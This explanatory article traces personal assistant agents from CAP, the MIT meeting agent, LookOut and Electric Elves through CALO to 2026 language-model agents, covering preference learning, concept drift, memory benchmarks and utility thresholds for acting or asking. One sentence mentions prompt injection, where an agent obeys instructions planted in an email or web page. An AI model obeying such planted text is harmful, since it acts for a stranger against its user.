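# Lessons for today's AI agents from the personal assistant agents of the 1990s and 2000s

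## Personal assistant agents from the early 1990s to 2026

A personal assistant agent is software that carries out tasks such as scheduling or handling email on behalf of one user. Research groups in the United States began putting such agents into offices in 1991, and over the next two decades they built programs that kept calendars, sorted mail and moved meetings when somebody was running late. The technology has changed almost completely since then. In a language-model agent of 2026, a large language model makes the decisions and can use other software as tools, and the agent accepts nearly any typed request. The user's role has changed much less, because delegation still means handing over a task and the authority to do it while remaining accountable for the result.

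### The Knowledge Navigator

J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each ran computing research at the US defence agency ARPA, described a personal assistant agent in 1968, before any working system existed. They imagined a program called OLIVER that would run in a computer network and take care of minor matters for its owner. *Secrets of Siri*, Weber's history from the Computer History Museum in California, quotes them telling readers who thought this sounded like a secretary that secretaries would have OLIVERs too.

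Many later builders got their picture of a personal assistant from *Knowledge Navigator*, a film Apple made in 1987 for a keynote by its chief executive, John Sculley, at Educom, a conference on higher education. According to Willison (2024), the computer scientist Alan Kay contributed to the concept. In the film, supposedly set in 2011, a professor of climate science sits at a touch-screen tablet. An artificial assistant called Phil, who appears on the screen as a young man in a bow tie, helps arrange the professor's day, searches for information, tracks down a colleague by video and fends off calls from the professor's mother. Phil talks fluently and finishes the professor's sentences.

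Other manufacturers followed with their own films. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, mention videos from Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Digital and a Japanese project called FRIEND21, all from 1990 and 1991. They wrote that the videos had made software assistants a hot topic, but that the artificial intelligence of the day fell well short of what the vendors were showing. Some people at Apple still tried to build such an assistant, and in 1990 a group left to found General Magic, which planned a permanently connected handheld computer with small software agents that could order lunch or find an airline reservation. The hardware arrived years late and was heavy and slow. Weber also describes Siri, the voice assistant that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, as an attempt at the film's conversational features.

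### Delegation against direct manipulation

Ordinary software in the 1990s worked by direct manipulation, in which the user starts and watches every action, as with icons and menus. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term in 1982 for systems with rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and immediate feedback. In a 1994 article excerpted by Elon University, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued that untrained users of large networks could not be expected to initiate every task and monitor every event. Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents* quote her term for the alternative, "indirect management", in which the person and the agent both start exchanges.

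Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997 and published excerpts in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Maes said a software agent differs from existing programs in four ways: it knows the individual user's habits and interests, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people with too much to do already delegate to students and secretaries, even when they could do the work themselves, and that computers would soon put everybody in that position. Shneiderman responded with demonstrations, including FilmFinder, which showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots that the user filtered with sliders until only a few titles remained. He argued that a person who can see all the possibilities and control the display can also take responsibility for the decision.

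Responsibility was the central issue for Shneiderman, and an accident at the second debate illustrates it. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a sort of agent. A colleague photographed the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because it focused on whatever lay in a narrow central area, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself in part for not explaining the camera, but also the photographer and the manufacturer, whose design gave no warning. The camera had worked as designed, but the photographer had let it choose what to focus on without knowing how it would choose.

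Two years later, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, proposed a middle ground in which either the user or the software may take the next step. This approach is now known as mixed initiative. Horvitz argued that designers should not use clever automation to make up for a bad interface, or rule out useful automation because the interface is already good. Most of the assistants described below ended up with some mix of user control and automation.

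### The main systems

| System | Years | Builder | Task | Users | Suggested or acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar Apprentice (CAP) | from June 1991 | Carnegie Mellon University | Managing a meeting calendar | One secretary at first, in daily work | Suggested |
| MIT meeting agent | 1992 | MIT Media Lab | Answering invitations, finding meeting times | Simulated data for eight hypothetical people | Suggested; designed to act when confident |
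| Maxims, the MIT email agent | mid-1990s | MIT Media Lab | Handling email | – | Set priorities on messages |
| LookOut | 1999 | Microsoft Research | Turning email into appointments | Several, in a study of timing | Did nothing, asked or acted |
| Electric Elves | from June 2000 | University of Southern California | Moving meetings, choosing speakers, ordering lunch | Nine, in daily work | Asked, then could act alone |
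| PTIME, part of CALO | 2003–2008 | SRI International | Scheduling meetings | Mainly controlled tests | Suggested ranked schedules |
| RADAR | from 2003, for five years | Carnegie Mellon University | Finding and completing tasks in email | About 700 people, in tests | Prepared work, asked before others could see it |

Only two rows describe agents that were used daily from the start. A secretary who managed a faculty member's calendar began using CAP in June 1991, which matched Licklider and Taylor's guess about who would get an OLIVER. CAP learned continually from the secretary's decisions and offered advice on new meetings.

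*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents that ran day and night at their builders' own research institute, with breaks for repairs. Each of nine people had a personal agent called Friday, which tracked its user's whereabouts through the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message to a phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others start. If no reply came, Friday had to decide. The builders saw this as a problem of adjustable autonomy, which is an agent's ability to change how much it decides by itself and how much it leaves to people. A transfer of control is the passing of a single decision from the agent to a person, or back. By the time of the report, the agents had monitored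 1,128 meetings. Of these, 285 were moved, 230 automatically and 55 by hand.

Chalupsky and colleagues believed Electric Elves was the first agent-based system used for routine tasks within a human organisation. That claim needs narrowing, because CAP had gone into routine office use nine years before Electric Elves started and inspired the first version of Friday. Electric Elves was new in using a set of agents that acted for several people at once, sometimes without asking and sometimes wrongly. Both systems were used by their builders' own colleagues. *Emma* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2008) reported that a later calendar assistant from the PTIME team was also deployed in-house, at SRI. People who work beside the developers can get help in person when something breaks, and they have reasons to be patient that ordinary customers lack.

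The MIT meeting agent, a working prototype, monitored how its user handled invitations and predicted the user's next response, with a confidence score for each prediction. The user set a confidence threshold, the level of certainty an agent must reach before it may suggest or take an action, and could set a second, probably higher, threshold above which the agent was allowed to reply without checking with the user. Kozierok and Maes tested the predictions on an invented professor, the professor's director and six students, with a made-up series of meetings that let them run through several months of scheduling quickly. Maxims, a similar agent for email, worked with the popular mail program Eudora and could rank messages by sender, MIT News reported. Maes told an interviewer in 1995 that the mail agent would probably become a product within two years. Elon University also keeps a record of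 the forecast.

LookOut was a testbed built on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, the program estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and withdrew with an apologetic gesture if the user didn't answer.

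RADAR had far more test users than all the others together, but none of them used it on their own mail. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces* that the team decided against using real inboxes because workloads differ too much to compare and because the privacy of correspondents, as well as users, was a concern. Instead, about 400 people in the main studies and 300 more in interim ones stood in for an absent conference planner with an overflowing mailbox. The studies provide good evidence about two hours of unfamiliar work, but they cannot show how people would use such an assistant over a year.

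### CALO

CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was by far the largest of these efforts. It ran from May 2003 to 2008, funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, under a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, a research institute in California, coordinated over 300 researchers from 25 universities and companies. They wanted a single assistant that could reason, learn from experience, take instructions, explain what it was doing and cope with surprises. Its intended duties included organising a user's files and contacts, preparing documents, transcribing meetings, handling routine paperwork and, through PTIME, managing the calendar. Each year, after CALO had worked with a user for a period, evaluators tested it with 153 questions, mostly about what it had learned of that user's life,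 and separated what it had learned in use from what developers had built in. The same DARPA programme also funded RADAR, with US$7 million for the first year, according to Computerworld's *The cognitive personal assistant*.

Despite its scale, CALO did not reach many offices. The 2006 version of its task and calendar assistant made real calendar changes and sent real emails, but it only simulated purchases and conference registrations. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) looks back on PTIME and describes experiments that imitated a period of real use in a controlled setting. CALO was mostly a demonstration, although Siri grew out of it.

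### What a language-model agent can do in 2026

Siri brought spoken requests to millions of phones in 2011, and from 2022 chatbots such as ChatGPT made free-form conversation with a computer ordinary. Weber, writing after that change, thought the harder half of the job was still to get many services to work together from start to finish. For example, an agent that chooses a well-reviewed restaurant without checking a map may get dinner delivered too late.

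Much of the progress since then has been on that half. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, describes systems with two parts. A language model interprets the situation and proposes the next action. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action, supplies the model with files and earlier results, keeps a memory and handles errors. Together they can work with a user's documents, applications, records and messages, and a single assignment may produce an updated workbook, a written report and matching changes to business records. The survey's main examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both best known as programming tools. With suitable orchestration, these agents can continue a job for several days and across separate sessions, and they now do part of the checking and revising that people used to do.

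Three technical differences from the older assistants matter most:

- **Open-ended language.** LookOut searched messages for dates and knew a stock of phrases such as "later in the week". RADAR's mail classifier recognised eight types of task. A language model takes the whole message, including the kinds of request nobody planned for.
- **General tool use.** The Electric Elves team needed special connecting software for flight data, restaurant sites and the office calendar, and then had to join components written in several programming languages. A harness gives one model access to many applications, and some agents can operate a web browser or a desktop directly.
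- **No hand-built list of actions.** The MIT meeting agent described each situation by 32 features fixed in advance and chose among calendar actions such as accepting or declining. Friday had separate decision models for moving meetings, volunteering its user for a talk and picking a speaker. A language-model agent composes its own sequence of steps.

The old lists of permitted actions were tedious to build, but they also limited the damage a program could do. A program that can only accept, decline or move a meeting cannot delete a folder or write to a client. Open-ended language also creates risk, because an agent that can follow any written instruction may follow one that a stranger has put in an email or a web page, a failure known as prompt injection.

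The newer agents have less of a lead over the older ones in long-running work. In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish tasks that end on delivery, such as sending a text message, from responsibilities that stay open as events come in. They still list personal agents that pursue a user's goals between requests as a direction for research. Managing a calendar is an open responsibility, and Electric Elves handled one of this kind for months, though in a very limited setting. Xu and colleagues also call the agent "accountable for the result", meaning that someone can check the outcome against the request, but a colleague whose meeting has disappeared will still take it up with the person the agent works for.

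Better language models should clearly fix some of the early agents' problems, such as misreading a date or lacking a type of request on their list. Other problems do not seem to come from a lack of intelligence. A user may be out of reach when a decision is needed. Users' habits also change, a problem known as concept drift, so an accurate record of last year's preferences misleads the agent. Users also need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand, which requires both a good agent and experience with it. Which of the early failures should better models fix?

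## How assistants learned a user's habits

A new assistant does not know that its user never sees students before ten or always books the small conference room. In the early 1990s, such knowledge usually came from rules the user wrote or from a description of the job that a programmer built in. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, objected to both. To write rules, users have to notice that an agent could help, describe the task in an abstract language and update the rules as their habits change. Built-in knowledge takes engineers a great deal of work and does not adapt to one person. They preferred an agent that learned by watching, which they said required two things. The user's behaviour has to be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn. It also has to differ from other people's, or a programmer could write it down once for everybody. This second condition matters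 again with language models, which start out with a great deal of knowledge about how people in general behave.

### CAP's nightly rules

CAP, the calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon, learned from a secretary's ordinary use of the calendar. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP suggested a default place, length, day and start time. The secretary kept or replaced each default, and CAP stored the finished entry as a training example, so nobody had to teach it separately.

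Each night the program built a decision tree from the latest 180 meetings. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The program picks the questions that best separate past meetings with different outcomes. It might first check whether one person or several are coming, and then, for a single visitor, whether that person is a student. CAP then turned each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if the only attendee is a student, book an hour." The secretary had new defaults by morning. Kozierok and Maes, comparing CAP with their own agent, mention that CAP also ran a neural network in competition with the tree.

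*Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994), by Tom Mitchell and colleagues, describes about five user-years of use of CAP, the assistant they built. CAP learned several thousand rules in that time, but it rebuilt them every night, so the total probably reflects the replacement of old rules as well as what CAP had learned. The method was practical enough for Electric Elves to borrow it later.

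Avrim Blum, also at Carnegie Mellon, tested other learning methods on the records of two CAP users and published the comparison in 1997. The method that did well, called Winnow, keeps a very large number of simple predictors, each with a weight. In Blum's version, each predictor is tied to one pair of details, such as a certain type of meeting with someone from a certain department, and makes a prediction only when both are present. The option with the most total weight becomes the overall prediction. Once the user has made the real choice, predictors that were wrong lose a large fraction of their weight. If the overall prediction was wrong, predictors that were right gain some. Useless predictors lose most of their influence after a few mistakes, so the program can start with far more predictors than it needs.

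| Prediction | CAP | Winnow |
|---|---|---|
| Location, first user | 64% | 75% |
| Start time, first user | 34% | 51% |
| Location, second user | 33% | 71% |

Both methods worked from the same records, so the differences come from the learning method. This is clearest for the second user's locations, where CAP got a third right although the calendar held enough information to get 71%. That part of the failure was due to weak technology. But even the better method missed about half of the start times, probably because a start time depends on when the other people are free, and a record of one person's past meetings doesn't contain that information. This was tolerable for CAP because the secretary could type over a wrong default in a second or two.

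### The start of a new semester

CAP's accuracy also dipped between semesters and then recovered, a clear case of concept drift. Habits the program had learned correctly in one semester could be out of date in the next. For example, a student meeting on Tuesday at ten may have been convenient in November but clashed with a lecture in January.

To keep up with changing habits, CAP learned from only the user's latest 180 meetings. For a user who adds fifteen meetings a week, that covers twelve weeks, so for the first month or so of a new term most of the examples come from the old one. A shorter window would drop the old term's meetings sooner but leave fewer examples to learn from, and a rule about a monthly committee might then rest on one or two cases. Winnow can adjust its weights after each meeting instead of waiting for a nightly rebuild, but it has to make mistakes first. A university's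 autumn timetable may also resemble the previous autumn's, but by then a twelve-week window has dropped the examples that would have helped.

The MIT group used the same remedy, deleting the oldest example whenever an agent's memory was full, but recognized its limits. Kozierok and Maes planned to compare this sharp cut-off with a gradual fading of old examples. They also proposed letting users tell the agent that some of their recent behaviour would soon stop being a good guide. They reasoned that preferred times change often at a university, while people's more general preferences tend to last.

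### Learning from the nearest examples

The MIT meeting agent stored every situation, described by 32 features, together with what the user had done. It compared each new invitation with all the stored examples instead of turning them into rules. Maes and Kozierok saw two advantages over CAP's trees. No detail was lost in summarising, and the agent could explain a suggestion by pointing to a similar occasion when the user had done the same thing.

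The agent's predictions depended on which situations it counted as similar, and it learned this from the user's actions, one feature at a time. It treated two values of a feature as close if they had usually gone with the same action. If a professor accepted nearly every invitation from both the department head and a funder, the agent treated those two people as similar, although it had no other information about them. The agent also weighted each feature by how well its current value had predicted the user's past actions. The distance between two situations was the weighted sum of the distances between their features. Because comparing all the examples with one another was slow, the agent recalculated these statistics overnight.

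For a new invitation the agent took the five nearest stored situations. Each action that occurred among them received a score based on the distances of the situations in which the user had taken it, and the agent predicted the action with the highest score. Then it calculated its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d/n) ÷ (d′/n′)) × t/m

Here d is the distance to the nearest situation with the predicted action, and n is the number of close situations with that action. The symbols d′ and n′ stand for the same quantities for all other actions, with n′ counted as at least 1. The agent considers m situations, five in the experiment, and t is the number of those within a maximum distance, set at 12. The bracket compares the support for the predicted action with the support for all other actions. The fraction t/m lowers the result when the agent has seen few situations like the present one.

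Suppose that an invitation arrives and these are the five nearest situations:

| Stored situation | Distance | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Accepted |
| B | 4 | Accepted |
| C | 5 | Accepted |
| D | 6 | Declined |
| E | 14 | Declined |

If each situation contributes one divided by its distance, accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95 and declining scores 1/6 + 1/14 = 0.24, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. The confidence calculation excludes situation E because it lies beyond the maximum distance. That leaves d = 2, n = 3, d′ = 6, n′ = 1 and t = 4. The bracket is 1 − (2/3) ÷ 6 = 0.89, and multiplying by 4/5 gives a confidence of 0.71. With so few neighbours, one example can matter a great deal. If the user had declined in situation A, the agent would predict that the user will decline, with a confidence of (1 − (2/2) ÷ (4/2)) × 4/5 = 0.40.

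When d/n is larger than d′/n′, the formula gives a negative number and the agent sets the confidence to 0. (Both papers print this inequality the wrong way round.) Negative numbers usually occur when the nearest situations contain several different actions. The confidence is a rough index, so a value of 0.71 does not mean that the agent is right 71% of the time. This matters when setting a confidence threshold. Kozierok and Maes intended to show users a graph of past right and wrong predictions to help them choose a threshold.

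The agent had two further ways to learn. After a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning and asked whether it had misjudged the importance of the initiator, another participant or the topic. If the user accepted an invitation the agent had expected them to decline, and gave the initiator as the reason, the agent raised the initiator's rating. It changed the rating more when the user's action was further from the predicted one, on a scale from declining outright to moving another meeting to attend. Users could also teach the agent with made-up examples. In the group's email agent, a user could create a dummy message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, and the agent would treat this as an example for all mail from that sender.

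In the published test, the agents improved quickly. Kozierok and Maes left each agent's first five predictions off their graphs because these were essentially random. After that, errors became rarer, and the agents ended up with high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. One user was among the easier to predict despite having fairly unusual preferences. Because this user disliked weekly meetings, each meeting needed a separate invitation, which gave the agent many similar cases to learn from instead of the one decision per term that a standing appointment requires.

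But the agents were predicting the answers of invented people. The experimenters gave each one a timetable and preferences, then chose answers to fit them. Real people are less consistent. Maes and Kozierok expected that to slow the agents down, and had only just begun trying the calendar agent on colleagues. CAP's percentages were mediocre, but they came from real calendars, so they are better evidence of what such learning could do in an office.

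### Habits and preferences

Even a complete record of someone's meetings is a poor guide to what that person wants. A professor may meet at eight in the morning because the dean asked for it, or because every later slot was taken. Oh and Smith (2005) worked on this problem at Carnegie Mellon a decade after CAP, in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*. They treated each scheduling decision as evidence for or against a preference for a time of day, and gave less weight to decisions that circumstances had probably forced.

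When a user proposed a time, the program counted it as a vote for that time, weighted by the share of the calendar that was still free. A slot chosen when nine in ten were taken therefore counted for a tenth of a vote. Refusing a free slot counted as a full vote against it. For confirmed meetings, the program also took rank into account, on the assumption that people show their real preferences more freely to juniors than to superiors. It then averaged the votes for neighbouring times, since someone who likes ten o'clock probably doesn't mind half past ten.

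In simulations of a four-person organisation, schedules made with the learned preferences were almost as good as those made with the true ones, with a difference of less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the simulated colleagues followed the rule about rank that the learning program assumed, and real colleagues may not. Better software does not solve the problem Oh and Smith worked on, because even an agent that can read ten years of its user's calendar in a minute sees only what happened.

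### Memory in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually learns about its user without any change to the model. The harness saves text about the user and later includes some of it in the model's input. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour. Explicit statements are often very informative but few, so many systems also rely on inference. In one of the designs in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of long-term personalisation, the agent decides what to keep, update or discard. The preferences are plain sentences, for example that a user avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition.

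The choice between CAP's rules and MIT's stored examples has returned in these systems. Some keep a file of notes, which the model reads in full each time. Others keep a large store of messages or extracted facts and retrieve the few that most resemble the current request. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Why Bother Me Again?*, using a test called MemPABench. They studied how users want an agent to behave: how much it should explain, whether it should ask before acting, and whether it should get in touch unprompted. Four simulated users, modelled on television comedy characters with names and places changed, each worked with the agent through 99 sessions covering four months. Each user had 14 such preferences at work and 14 in private life, and five of the 28 changed during that time. The users never stated the setting they wanted and only reacted to what the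 agent did, much as CAP's secretary did by typing over a default.

| Memory | Correct at the end | Correct both at work and in private, where the two differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval (three systems) | about 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| Model told the preference | 96–100% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

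Random choice would have scored 45.2% in the column for correct answers at the end. Four months of retrieval-based memory therefore gave no measurable improvement over chance, while the file of notes added about ten points. The file also helped the agent follow changes, but the agent still failed on three-quarters of them.

The same file made the agent no better at keeping work and private preferences separate, and possibly worse. In 26.9% of the cases where a user wanted different things in the two settings, the agent carried one setting's preference into the other. There were only 18 such pairs of preferences among the four users, so the percentages are rough. One user had asked the agent, in a private session, to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, so the agent also applied it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together. This mistake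 can happen because a written summary includes the circumstances of an action only if its writer adds them, whereas the MIT agent stored them with every action.

Retrieval has the opposite weakness. It keeps the circumstances but fails to find them. When Li and colleagues examined what information the MemPABench models had when they made each decision, the retrieval systems had supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, against 60 of 111 for the file. In one case, a retrieval system returned an earlier unprompted reminder but not the user's objection to it, and the agent chose frequent reminders. These systems look for text on a similar subject. The MIT agent handled language much more crudely, but it based its measure of similarity on what the user had done, so it favoured features that had predicted the user's decisions. This approach might be worth trying again.

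Agents do better with preferences about content, such as favourite foods or topics. *PERMA* (Li et al., 2026) reports that agents with similar retrieval systems answered most questions about content preferences correctly. These preferences are easier to retrieve because the question resembles what the user said earlier, as a question about restaurants resembles a remark about food. An agent deciding whether to ask before sending an email needs to find an earlier complaint that does not much resemble that decision.

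### When the user's life changes

CAP had to wait for new meetings before it could learn about a new academic term. A language-model agent could in principle respond to drift sooner. If a user tells it about a new job, it can work out that some old preferences have probably lapsed.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested in *HorizonBench* whether models notice when a user's preferences change. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, most of it emotional support, storytelling and romance. Occasionally a user mentions a life event that changes some of their preferences, without saying what the new ones are. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. The model later has to choose the most suitable of five replies, and one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

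The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores understate the models' ability because the test kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, so comparisons within the test are more informative. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The models therefore have a slight bias towards outdated preferences, but a much larger general difficulty with using a long history.

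Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 200 of the questions. With the whole history, they scored 28.5% and 63.5%. They scored no better when given only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passages was not the problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. When told to note changed preferences and then answer from the notes, the models did worse than with the whole history, scoring 21.5% and 42.0%. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions, so the intended answers were not obscure.

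An agent would also make mistakes if it assumed that every piece of news changed a user's preferences. To make their simulations realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks, asking about their planned events and the preferences those events might affect. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, the other events left people's preferences largely unchanged. An agent given news of a user's new job therefore has to estimate whether the job has changed the user's preferences, and often the user would not know either.

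### What general knowledge can replace

The MIT agents started with random guesses. A language model starts with sensible ones: it can guess that a job interview needs a quiet room and that a lunch should not begin at four. It also understands a direct instruction. In MemPABench, models that had the user's preference in front of them chose the right setting at least 96% of the time. One sentence can therefore replace the dozens of examples that CAP would have needed, as long as the user thinks to say it. (Acting on it is harder. Models that had correctly chosen to hide their reasoning sometimes explained themselves anyway.)

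General knowledge helps much less with preferences that users do not state. Li and colleagues had a model predict each MemPABench user's settings from a profile alone. It got 46.4% right, barely above the 45.2% expected by chance, and 53.2% when it knew which television character the profile was based on. The model could infer almost nothing from a person's work and personality about when that person likes an assistant to ask first.

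The way the HorizonBench questions were chosen gives a more favourable picture. Five models tried each candidate question without the user's history, and all five got the same question wrong only 9.4% of the time. If they had been guessing blindly and independently, this would have happened about a third of the time. In most cases, then, something other than the user's history led at least one model to the right reply. Some of this may be real insight into people, and some may come from clues in the wording of the options.

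Neither test uses a real person's calendar. A closer comparison with CAP would give a language model the first fifty entries in a secretary's calendar and have it predict the next ones. The evidence so far suggests that general knowledge makes up for much of the early shortage of examples when users are alike or say what they want. It helps little when users differ and don't say what they want, which is where Maes and Kozierok thought learning was needed. It can also cause mistakes. In MemPABench's tests of context and change, most of the wrong choices matched what the model would have done with no memory. A language model's guesses are wrong in the same direction for every user with unusual tastes, whereas the MIT agents' early errors had no consistent direction.

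General knowledge cannot remove drift, because a model's training does not include the fact that a particular user's Tuesdays are now full. The old systems were safer in one respect, since CAP's outdated examples dropped out after 180 more meetings whether or not anyone noticed they were wrong, while a sentence in a memory file stays until something rewrites it. Kozierok and Maes suggested that users tell the agent when their habits are about to change. That suggestion looks better now than it did then, because users no longer need a special command and a single sentence helped both of the newer models, although users still have to remember to say it.

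## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has predicted what its user would do must still decide how to use that prediction. For example, if it is fairly sure the user would accept an invitation, it can send the acceptance, suggest it, or say nothing.

Users of the MIT meeting agent set two confidence thresholds. The agent stayed silent when its confidence was below the lower threshold, made a suggestion when it was between the two, and replied on its own when it was above the higher one. It could also list what it had done on its own. Kozierok and Maes wanted users to hand over work gradually, so a new user could set the higher threshold too high for the agent to reach and lower it later.

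The scheme doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. Accepting an unwanted lunch with a student would require only an apology, while declining a meeting with the dean could do lasting harm. Yet an agent with a confidence of 0.8 in each action would be allowed to take both or neither. Kozierok and Maes allowed for this a little: in their example, the user lets the agent act only when the meeting is also some time away, which leaves time to notice and undo a mistake. But a user would have to think of every such condition in advance.

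### LookOut's expected utilities

Horvitz designed LookOut to account for the harm from mistakes when choosing whether to act, ask or stay silent. LookOut used a text classifier, trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not, to estimate the probability that the user wanted the calendar. It then chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

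Call the probability that the user wants help p. Every option has two possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. If A stands for acting, Q for asking and N for doing nothing, with a subscript 1 when the user wants help and 0 when the user does not, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × A₁ + (1 − p) × A₀
- Asking: p × Q₁ + (1 − p) × Q₀
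- Doing nothing: p × N₁ + (1 − p) × N₀

When the user wants help, acting is usually best and doing nothing is worst. When the user doesn't, the order is reversed. The best choice therefore changes as p rises. Setting the second and third expressions equal and solving for p gives the point at which asking becomes better than doing nothing:

p = (N₀ − Q₀) ÷ [(N₀ − Q₀) + (Q₁ − N₁)]

The term N₀ − Q₀ is the cost of a needless question, and Q₁ − N₁ is the gain from a welcome one. The point at which acting becomes better than asking comes from the same steps:

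p = (Q₀ − A₀) ÷ [(Q₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − Q₁)]

Here are some invented utilities for a program that can fill in a draft appointment:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the draft | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The lower threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, and the upper one is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. At a probability of 80%, the program should fill in the draft, because doing so has an expected utility of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for asking.

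Now suppose that acting means sending the appointment to a client, and that doing so wrongly has a utility of 0. The upper threshold rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%. At the same 80% probability, acting now has an expected utility of only 0.80, so the program should ask. A fixed pair of thresholds can't account for this change, because the program is as sure as before of what the user wants and only the harm from a mistake has increased.

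LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change them or set the two thresholds directly, as in the MIT agent. Horvitz remarked that users who set the thresholds directly are still implicitly assuming some set of utilities. A user who picks 33% and 75% has in effect decided how bad needless questions and unwanted actions are, and has applied that judgment to every action the agent can take.

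The utilities could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing important. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so the program should offer help even when it is less certain that the user wants it.

The cost of interruption has a less obvious effect. Suppose that the user in the first example is busy, and a needless question now has a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The lower threshold rises to 50% and the upper one falls to 50%, so there is no longer any probability at which asking is best. The program asks less, as a busy user would hope, but it also acts alone in cases where it used to check first. An unwanted draft would probably bother a busy user more as well, which pushes the upper threshold back up. Even so, any design that treats questions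 as expensive gives the agent a reason to go ahead without permission. (A user who cannot answer at all is the extreme case, and the Electric Elves team handled it with a more elaborate kind of planning.)

Horvitz's paper describes no trial comparing this rule with simpler ones. The argument for the rule is that it follows from the utilities, which someone has to supply.

### Waiting for the right moment

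Even an offer of help that the user wants can come too early. Horvitz had LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off for the longest messages. LookOut used such a curve to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. It could also learn an individual user's timing or, if the user preferred, wait for a fixed period.

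Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles aim to limit the harm from wrong guesses. One is to do less when unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right page. Other principles call for easy ways to start the service, dismiss it and correct its work. In the formula, a mistake the user can fix with one click has a higher A₀, so the agent may act at a lower probability.

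LookOut also had a manual mode, in which it put a red check mark on its icon instead of stepping in. Users could hover over the icon to see what the program would have done. This mode required almost no attention from users and let them judge the program's decisions before allowing it to act.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Before LookOut, Horvitz worked on Lumiere, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993 and tried to recognise when someone using a program such as Excel needed help. In preparatory studies, experts watched people work and tried to tell from their behaviour what the trouble was. The researchers built what they learned into Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to connect possible causes with observable clues. The clues were the user's background and recent actions, the state of the program, and the words of any question the user had typed.

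Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a first-hand account on his website, that the prototypes calculated both which kind of help the user probably needed and the probability that the user would not mind being bothered with it. Help appeared only when the second probability passed a threshold. Every offer came with a "volume control", a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", so the user could change the threshold as soon as an offer annoyed them. The offer appeared in a small window that did not take over the keyboard and disappeared with a brief apology if the user ignored it. Another design stayed silent and collected suggested readings for the user to look at later.

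Millions of people instead met the Office Assistant, an animated character in Microsoft Office 97 that usually appeared as a paper clip and became known as Clippy. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, 1998) describes the Lumiere prototypes as the basis for the Office Assistant, but the account on the website describes a more limited connection. Bayesian models interpreted questions and context when a user asked the character for help, but the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to decide when it should offer a tip unprompted. Horvitz writes that the researchers were worried when they heard of this plan, and hoped that later versions would adopt their method and their self-dismissing windows.

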